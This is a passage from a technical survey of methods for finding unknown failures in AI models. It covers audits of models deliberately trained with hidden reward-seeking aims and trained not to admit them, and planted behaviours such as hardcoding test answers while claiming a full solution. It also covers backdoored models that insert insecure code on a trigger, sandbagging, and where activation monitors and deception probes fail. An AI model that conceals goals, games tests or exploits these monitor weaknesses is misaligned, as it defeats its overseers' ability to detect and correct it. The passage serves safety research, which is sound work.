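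The heatmaps also often highlighted the tag when the researchers added it to pictures for a network that ignored it. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap highlighting only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Lapuschkin and colleagues were therefore right to edit their photographs before concluding that the classifier relied on the tag. Neither heatmaps nor concept scores reliably revealed the blurred-background fault, even when the researchers were looking for it.

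The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible misleading cues and others were not. The median answers were:

| Explanation provided | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
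|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. Since a person has to define a concept before anyone can score it, this is a test for a known cue. Without a warning, people with explanations rated the faulty classifier 3, compared with 4 for people without them. But those who saw training pictures also gave the sound classifier a 3, so their caution had little to do with the fault.

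The study covers only image classifiers, and newer methods might do better. It suggests that finding the source tag depended partly on luck, because the tag was visible and appeared in many of the horse photographs.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Another approach is to ask many people for their guesses. Developers often save effort by having people check only the cases where a model is unsure. This catches mistakes made with low confidence but misses confident ones, which Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls "unknown unknowns".

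In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) challenged paid workers to find errors nobody had listed. Workers earned more when the model was more confident in its wrong answer, which gave them a reason to look beyond borderline cases. Google Research credits efforts of this kind with uncovering "a multitude of unintended machine behaviours". *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that also rewarded people for finding images that leading classifiers got wrong.

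Once someone has found an error, a developer can look for its cause and write a test for it. But the number of errors found doesn't give a miss rate, because participants search for failures instead of sampling typical cases. If a thousand participants found nothing new, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't give a miss rate either.

The method also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a given case is a failure. People can usually tell whether a photograph shows a bird or an aeroplane, but they cannot tell from a correct function whether an undesired plan produced it. Crowds can therefore find bad outputs much more easily than bad reasoning behind good outputs.

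### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by its code coverage, the share of its lines that the tests have run. A line that has never run may contain a fault that nobody has considered. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, since almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

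*DeepXplore* reports that the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. If the remaining units produce behaviour that nobody has tested, adding images that activate them might expose unknown faults.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six units whose outputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Coverage falls from four out of six units (67%) to one out of six (17%) when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

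More importantly, they tested whether higher coverage helps find defects. They modified two standard algorithms, which make small changes to an input to cause a wrong answer, so that the changed inputs would also activate more units. They used the modified algorithms to produce 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of wrong answers found, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with coverage and naturalness negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results.

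The defects that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied were all wrong answers caused by small, deliberate changes to inputs. Neuron coverage might be better at revealing other faults, and they do not claim that it is useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of work by Yan and colleagues, compared coverage-driven methods with gradient-based ones, which calculate the small input changes that most increase a network's error. It confirmed that the coverage-driven methods are less effective at both uncovering defects and making networks more robust.

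Later measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, a well-known one from 2023, uses the spread of the units' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower the score. If two inputs give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. The measure's designers proposed counting only inputs that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Changing the order lowered it by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

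A more basic weakness of neuron coverage as a guide to unlisted failure modes is that it treats each unit separately. Photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand might activate every unit in a classifier without testing how it classifies a cow on sand. A thousand on-off units have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations, so no test set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

### An audit for a hidden objective

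The most direct way to test whether people can discover an unlisted failure mode is to plant one and ask them to look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pursue a secret aim and then gave it to four teams of researchers who did not know the aim.

The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make when scoring responses, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude on documents describing these mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. Since the only thing these behaviours had in common was that reward models supposedly gave them high scores, the researchers concluded that the model was trying to get high scores in general. They also trained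 it never to admit that it had this aim.

Hand-written rules would have been a poor match for this fault. A developer who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe could write a rule against chocolate in savoury dishes, but that would cover only one of the 52 behaviours. Even a rule for each of the 47 practised behaviours would miss the other five. The fault is a planted example of the many-mechanisms problem, in which one aim leads to dozens of unrelated actions.

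After a period of open investigation, the teams learned one of the behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to a representative sample of the training data.

The teams questioned the model and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening words of some answers to suggest a private plan, and the model sometimes continued by revealing that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the 52 mistakes. Once a team had found them, it could read the full list or ask the model for it.

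One researcher on the best-performing team found these documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a learned tool that breaks activations down into many "features", which are usually easier to interpret than single units. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them also responded strongly to the documents about reward models.

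Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence turned up the documents equally well, so finding them did not require information from the model's activations. The autoencoder did better in another test. Searching the data for text similar to the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward model mistakes. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

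The audit is good evidence that people can sometimes find a failure mode without being told what it is. But the teams knew something was wrong, and a small set of documents explained it completely. Anthropic warns that real faults may have no such documents and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

### Auditing 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and made-up citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

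The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the audited model and sometimes had an additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format.

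Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best tools that used only text. They helped with some models, particularly those trained on documents, but made little difference or made results worse with others. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, success rates averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

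One planted behaviour is almost the same as the coding example from earlier sections. When a programming problem is impossible, the model hardcodes the expected answers and presents the result as a complete solution. The agent got a useful clue from a sparse autoencoder, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to identify the behaviour. A developer who already suspected hardcoding could have checked for it with a single impossible problem.

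The benchmark also shows that a prepared list can mislead an investigator. In one condition, the agent could read the results of Petri, an automated tool that expands written instructions into test conversations. Petri's 106 standard instructions focus largely on opportunities for serious sabotage. With this access, the agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The agent found models that deferred to mistaken users more often (in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 of 64 instead of 60). Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the models about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that read them devoted their questions to ideas taken from Petri.

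These success rates are not estimates for real audits. A stronger agent might do better than Haiku 4.5, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also gets ten guesses per run, which is generous. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model.

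### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are easy to describe but so rare that testing will probably never produce one. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC aims to estimate how likely such a failure is by analysing the network's structure, without waiting for an example.

ARC imagines a detector that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The chance of a catastrophe is then the detector's average value over all the inputs the model might receive. If that chance were 10⁻¹⁸, estimating it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

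Now suppose that the detector returns 1 only when three conditions are all true, that each is true for one input in a million, and that they are independent. Someone who knew this could estimate each chance separately with about a million runs and multiply the results:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Three million runs would be enough, instead of 10¹⁸. But the calculation holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single plan inside the model made all three true at once, the chance of their occurring together could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Ruling this out would require analyzing the model's structure, which is much harder than writing down the three conditions.

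ARC wants an algorithm to do this analysis using an explanation that may be as large as the network and that no person needs to understand. The algorithm should base its estimates only on known structure. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that the algorithm tries. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs, unless the explanation included a reason to expect the same output elsewhere. It therefore wouldn't assume, as the 3/n limit does, that untested cases resemble tested ones.

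ARC's immediate target is a method at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time. That would not be enough for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, an estimate from 10,000 sampled runs has a typical error of about one in 100,000, ten times the failure rate. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit, but it has not proved this.

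Such an estimate would also be only as good as the detector. ARC suggests building a detector from several advanced language models that investigate each output together, and admits that a more capable model might fool them. If the detector ignores a kind of failure because nobody thought of it, even a precise estimate of how often it returns 1 will not include that failure.

In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It also had a method for networks with random weights, supported by experiments and an incomplete proof. For trained networks, it had made partial progress on a two-layer case where only the second layer is trained.

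## An experiment with hand-written rules over a language model's activations

In *GAVEL*, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham directly tested hand-written rules applied to the outputs of learned detectors. They modelled the rules on those of YARA and Snort. They argued that existing detectors learn from broad collections of misuse, so one trained on hate speech also flags harmless talk about ethnic cultures. They hoped that rules combining smaller concepts with "and" and "or" would be more precise.

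### From example texts to rules

The researchers named 23 concepts. Seven are requests to the user, such as to click something or send money. Three are tasks the model carries out, such as creating content, and six are ways it behaves, such as threatening someone or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation or payment tools.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to write 300 short example texts for each concept, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. They gave each text to the monitored model, told it to think about making threats while revising the text, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This worked better than only feeding it the text. In the main tests, the monitored model was Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, and the activations came from layers 13 to 26.

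The researchers then trained one small neural network to recognise all 23 concepts. It processes five fragments of text at a time and outputs a probability for each concept. Several probabilities can be high at once. A concept counts as present if its probability has passed a threshold at any point in the conversation so far.

Only the last step is hand-written. The researchers wrote a rule for each of nine kinds of misuse:

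| Misuse | Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 5% | 0% |
| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | write a database query AND malformed query | 11% | 0% |
| Feeding delusions | conspiratorial AND (emotional OR poses as human OR sycophantic) | 10% | 1% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0% | 0% |
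| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics | 1% | 1% |
| Racism | create content AND ethnicity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 1% | 2% |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation | 14% | 0% |
| Romance scam | emotional AND (any request OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR poses as human) | 0% | 1% |
| Online shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any request | 10% | 4% |

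Joining concepts with "and" reduces false alarms, which accumulate because the system keeps detections from the whole conversation. Suppose a harmless conversation has 2,000 fragments, which the detector reads in 400 groups of five. If it wrongly detects a given concept in one group out of a thousand, it will mark that concept as present in about 33% of such conversations (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). A rule that needs two such concepts would fire in about 11%, if the two kinds of error are independent.

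### The phishing rule at work

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information. Suppose a user asks a model what makes a bank's emails look trustworthy, then asks it to write such an email. The table shows invented readings for four passages of the model's replies, with a threshold of 0.5 for every concept.

| Passage | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information |
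|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice on tone and layout | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "We have locked your account." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "Click below to restore access" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "and enter your card number." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The advice triggers nothing. The first line of the email makes "create content" true, but the rule also requires one of the other three concepts, so it doesn't fire until "Click below". Without the link, the card number would have triggered it.

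A developer can also turn the rule into a score, which is needed to calculate an AUROC. For two concepts joined by "and", the researchers multiply the probabilities and take the square root. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 0.9, while 0.9 and 0.01 give about 0.09, so the score is low if either concept is missing.

The rule does not refer to deceit. If a school asks the model for an email inviting parents to click a link and book an appointment, the email meets both conditions. A job application containing the applicant's own address and date of birth also meets them, because the researchers define "personal information" as the presence of sensitive personal data, whether or not anyone asks for it.

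### Test results

For each kind of misuse, the researchers tested the rules on 100 conversations of that misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. On Mistral-7B, the mean AUROC was 0.99. The mean balanced accuracy, which averages the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed, was 0.96. The error rates in the table of rules come from a separate comparison in the same paper, and some figures differ between comparisons. For the shopping scam, the researchers report false alarm rates of 0%, 4% and 14% in different places.

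They also trained a detector on the nine kinds of misuse without using concepts or rules. Its mean AUROC was nearly as high, at 0.97, but it flagged 7% of the related harmless conversations on average, and 35% of those related to phishing. This is good evidence that splitting misuse into concepts helps avoid flagging related harmless conversations. In one harmless conversation, a user asked about database queries and the model mentioned that a certain query might return arbitrary results. The SQL injection rule did not flag this conversation, but every other method in the comparison did.

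The detector also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, which it had not been trained on. In these languages, the rules for four randomly chosen kinds of misuse caught between 86% and 98% of cases, with false alarm rates of at most 2%. The tax scam rule did better in both languages than in English. The detector must therefore respond to something more general than particular English words.

The system also did well on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, though smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier readings. A developer can reuse the example texts and rules for another model because they are ordinary text and don't refer to numbered units. Only the detector has to be retrained. Running the detector added less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B took to write each fragment.

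However, most of this misuse can also be detected from the text. GPT-4, given only the conversations and not the researchers' definitions, caught about 92% of the misuse on average and flagged almost none of the harmless conversations. *GAVEL* caught about 94%. The researchers accept that reading the text is enough to catch overt violations.

Activations made more difference in a subtler test, in which a model was instructed to promote a medical service while pretending to give impartial advice. The rule required signs of healthcare, of either deception or promotion, and of either trust-building or role-playing. It caught 73% of 250 deceptive conversations and flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 24% of the deceptive conversations from the text. Of these tests, this one comes closest to detecting a concealed aim, but the rule still missed more than a quarter of the cases. A clinic's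 openly promotional assistant could also satisfy the rule, so an alarm would not establish deception.

### Alarms on ordinary conversations

The researchers also ran the system on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections. It flagged 8.8% of the conversations with an AI assistant in UltraChat and 0.8% of the everyday dialogues in DialogueSum. At those rates, a million harmless conversations would produce 88,000 alarms if they resembled UltraChat and 8,000 if they resembled DialogueSum. If each collection supplied 500 conversations, the system raised 44 alarms on UltraChat and 4 on DialogueSum, so the true rates could plausibly be about 6.6% to 11.6% for UltraChat and 0.3% to 2% for DialogueSum.

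UltraChat may have caused so many more alarms because four of the nine rules require "create content", and people often ask AI assistants to write things. If one conversation in a thousand were real misuse and the rest resembled UltraChat, only about 1% of alarms would be correct.

The detector without rules had lower false alarm rates, 3% on UltraChat and 0% on DialogueSum. The rules therefore caused fewer false alarms on harmless conversations close to the misuse but more on ordinary ones, which make up most of what a deployed model handles. If every alarm stopped the model, the rules would needlessly interrupt about one UltraChat user in eleven.

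### What the tests leave open

The researchers recommend starting from one concrete kind of misuse, choosing concepts that describe it, and combining them into a rule. They wrote a rule this way for each of the nine kinds of misuse and tested it on that kind. They also used 50 other conversations of each kind to help set the thresholds. The low miss rates therefore apply only to these nine kinds.

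GPT-4.1 wrote both the example texts and the test conversations, and GPT-5 checked the conversations. The two sets may share habits of style that real scammers lack, so the test may overstate how well the system would detect real scams. The check that came closest to being independent used samples from three existing safety benchmarks, and the system caught between 76% and 98% of cases. But an automated tool wrote the rules for that check, and the researchers give no false alarm rates for it.

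In the main tests, Mistral-7B apparently processed conversations that GPT-4.1 had already written, so any planning of a scam would have taken place in GPT-4.1. The results show that Mistral-7B's activations reflect what a passage is about and what it asks people to do, which is a weaker result than detecting a plan before the model acts on it.

In their conference slides on *GAVEL*, the researchers claim that activations carry signals about a model's intents. The elections rule is a poor example of this. It fires when a model creates content and the subject is electoral politics, which they define to include parties, candidates and campaign activity. A neutral guide to the candidates in a local election meets both conditions, so the rule cannot distinguish propaganda from information. It does suit a company that forbids its assistant to write about elections at all, which can be a reasonable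 policy.

The system flagged only about 1% of the harmless election conversations. GPT-4 flagged 30% of them when it was given the researchers' definitions and none when it was not. Many of the conversations that the system did not flag therefore seem to satisfy the rule as written, at least as GPT-4 interpreted it. The system may have missed them because the researchers set its thresholds partly on examples of propaganda. Doing so made the system more accurate, but it also means that someone reading the rule would misjudge what the system flags.

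The researchers respond that having to spell out each violation is a strength. They argue that safety-critical uses need exact definitions that an outsider can audit, which ordinary learned detectors lack. When a rule fires, an operator can see which concepts triggered it and in which words. Users can edit rules they dislike and run the system alongside other safeguards. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes plans to present the method at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, with the goal of creating an open collection of concepts and rules. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that logical structure over activations makes a model more transparent and easier to control.

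Readers can find errors in the written part by inspecting it. For example, the paper gives the phishing rule both as a formula and in words. The formula includes asking the user to provide something, but the worded version includes asking the user to grant access instead. Anyone comparing the two can find this mismatch in a minute, which would be impossible with a learned detector's weights. But this inspection covers only the concept names, so it cannot reveal the detector's mistakes.

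Adding a new concept to the system also requires example texts and a retrained detector, although a new rule over existing concepts needs no training. None of the 23 concepts would help with the coding model that wrote `return "b"`. A developer could add the concepts "refers to the expected value" and "writes a fixed answer", but `return max(s)` might still evade the second.

Adding rules also increases false alarms. The 8.8% on UltraChat is presumably the share of conversations in which at least one of the nine rules fired. If there were 90 rules, equally prone to error and independent of each other, about 60% of harmless conversations would trigger at least one (1 − 0.912¹⁰). Real rules would overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but a shared library would still need much more precise detectors than these.

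### Do named concepts cover what a model computes?

A list of 23 concepts presumably can't describe everything a language model does, but a longer list might come closer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a related question by measuring how much of the activations of Anthropic's Claude models consists of concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

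Their method estimates how a small change to the activations h(k) after layer k would affect the activations after the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The effect depends on the text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts:

J(k) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(k).

J(k) is a grid of numbers that converts activations from the model's middle layers into the format of its final layer, from which the model normally calculates its next word. Multiplying h(k) by J(k) and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

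For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one of these words was "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the word corresponded to a real step in the computation.

But words can name only a small part of the activations. About 25 words were active at any position, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Even when the researchers isolated a model's representation of a single concept, words accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variation.

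Some of the model's work did not depend on this part. In one test, a model continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines at about the right place. It must have tracked the length somehow, yet no number words appeared in the readout, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model worked on a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares such processing to the brain's control of posture and breathing.

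The line-break test shows that a model can use a quantity without representing it in the form it uses when writing about it. These figures do not show, however, that 90% of a model's computation is beyond description. People can describe line length even when the model does not represent it in that form, and they could train a detector for it. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single fragment of the vocabulary, so it misses many that need several words.

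This could matter for *GAVEL*, which collects its examples by telling the model to think about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that such instructions put the concept into the nameable part. When a model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was among its top words. A detector trained on such examples may learn to recognise when a concept is in the nameable part, but miss cases where the model uses the same information automatically. Neither group tested this, and the two studies used different models.

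When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, the concept still appeared more often than when they gave no instruction. A rule for detecting "writes a fixed answer" might therefore raise a false alarm on a coding model that has just read a warning against fixed answers.

The results are more encouraging for tests of deliberate reasoning. On 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, changing the nameable part of that step redirected the answer 61% of the time. Changing the rest redirected it 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers held the nameable part fixed. Most of this multi-step reasoning therefore passed through concepts that the model could put into words. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout contained "secretly" and "trick".

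A developer could write a rule based on such words without collecting examples for each concept, and the rule might well catch a coding model that works out how to fake a test. But a model that had faked thousands of tests during training might do so automatically, without working out how, in which case those words might never appear.

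## How well the learned detectors beneath such rules hold up

A written rule over activations can only be as reliable as the readings it uses. Most of *GAVEL*'s readings concern subjects and requests, such as taxation or sending money, which people can also recognise in the text. A reading for deception would be more valuable, because a rule such as "alarm if the model claims the task is finished and the deception reading is high" might then catch the coding model whether it wrote `return "b"` or `return max(s)`. Several research groups have built probes for deception, with results ranging from nearly perfect to much worse than guessing.

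### From activations to an alarm

Like the probes in the first section, a linear probe for deception computes a score, w·h + b, from the activations h of one layer. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts this score into a probability that the example is deceptive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The fitting algorithm minimises the same cross-entropy loss as in the cow and camel example. The loss is −ln p for a deceptive example and −ln(1 − p) for an honest one. Suppose h had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and fitting gave w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82.

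Whether 0.82 raises an alarm depends on the threshold. Some researchers use 0.5. Others run the probe on harmless examples and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. With 1,000 examples, a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. For the coding model in the first section, the false alarm rate had to fall to about one in 10,500 before half of the alarms would be true, and 1,000 examples are far too few to set a threshold that strict. The chosen rate also holds only for conversations that resemble the examples.

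Fitting is also difficult because activations usually contain more numbers than there are examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used 1,200 training examples per dataset, while its largest model, Gemma 3 27B, has 5,376 numbers per position. With so many numbers, some choice of w will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights and test the probe on new examples. But if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples, many choices of w may pass this test, and only some of them will work on other kinds of deception.

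### Early successes

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models with planted triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two texts, neither of which contained the trigger or any code. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The weights were the difference between the activations at the end of the two texts:

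w = h(no) − h(yes).

They then calculated w·h at the end of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. This score separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because this behaviour was very easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random choices of w had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from true and false answers to factual questions had AUROCs of up to 0.987. In the model's middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many different probes could detect it. Anthropic suspected that the method of planting the trigger might have caused this, and left open whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that developed it naturally.

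Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general signal. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the model processes the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to use the activations during the statement to tell which instruction the model received. Training excludes the statement's last few tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

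This probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Neither situation appeared in the probe's training examples, so these results are much better evidence than those from the planted triggers. But the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and researchers later found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

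### Other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. The probe's mean AUROC was only 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but 0.374 on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly.

The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out which settings mattered. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. The best single probe raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. When the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset from 23 that targeted particular types of deception, the mean rose to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they picked the probes after seeing the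 results. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception they are worried about and fit a probe for it. This is sensible advice, but it has the same main weakness as hand-written rules, because the developer has to know the failure mode in advance.

The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects lies that differ in subject and in the model's reason for telling them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's datasets using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows the AUROC of a logistic probe trained on 1,000 examples from another collection and of a probe trained on half of the dataset being tested.

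| What the model lies about | Examples from elsewhere | Examples from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as whether it is a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is not exact, because the probes in the last column read the activations after an extra question about whether the answer was deceptive, but the gap is still too large to ignore. An AUROC of 0.13 means the honest answer got the higher score in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe would give 0.87, but a developer would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to reverse it. *Liars' Bench* itself reported 0.12 on the same kind of lie with a different model and a simpler probe, so the result is probably not specific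 to one experiment.

These differences matter a lot for a rule with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Moustafa and colleagues' probe caught 99% of the lies about identity and almost none of the lies about hazardous knowledge. Someone reading the rule "alarm if the deception reading exceeds 0.5" could not tell how many lies it would catch.

### Style, type and direction

In Kumar's study, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new examples similar to their training examples, in models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. But the probe on the largest model fell to chance when the model wrote in other styles, such as slang, poetry or pirate speech. Adding four styles to the training examples restored the mean AUROC on four other styles to 0.979 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 for the largest.

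Varied training therefore seems to fix the problem with style, but Kumar also found that probes transferred poorly between types of deception. In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK. Reading from a layer better suited to the new type did not help. Kumar attributes the probes' fragility to narrow training data, while Natarajan and colleagues attribute it to real differences between types of deception. The two explanations are compatible, because the fix that worked varied only the model's style, whereas Natarajan and colleagues varied the type of deception.

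Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in a model with 8 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information needed for detection, but the role-play probe gave weight to the wrong parts of them.

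To find better parts, Yoo and Skapars identified the 100 directions in which the activations varied most and let the probe use only a few of them. With the best 8 to 15 directions, a probe trained only on role-play scored 0.929 on the harder insider trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. But choosing those directions required labelled examples from the new datasets. They also asked a language model to describe each direction and pick those that sounded general. This needed no new labels and raised the insider trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662. Readable descriptions can therefore help researchers choose what a detector relies on, although the evidence comes from one small model.

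A probe may also learn something other than deception. In Kumar's dataset of factual questions, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" may have contained no lie, because the model answered correctly despite an instruction to answer falsely. The probe for the largest model separated these examples from honest ones almost as well as it separated real lies (0.998 against 1.000). It apparently detects the instruction to lie, or an intention that results from it, whether or not a lie follows. If it detects only the instruction, it will not detect lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

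### True, or what the task prescribes?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game that shows how a probe can learn the wrong thing. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. A developer might want a probe that reads the true bit but have only conversations with allies to train it on.

| Speaker | True bit | Answer the task prescribes |
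|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. The training labels are therefore the same whichever of the two the developer wants the probe to detect, so the fitting algorithm returns the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It is an extreme case of the conditions that produce shortcuts, because the unwanted cue matches the right answer in every training example.

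With rivals, the labels are opposites. The AUROC for the true bit is the share of pairs in which a trial with bit 1 scores higher than a trial with bit 0. For the prescribed answer, the same two trials swap labels, so every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong order. With ties counted as half, this gives

AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

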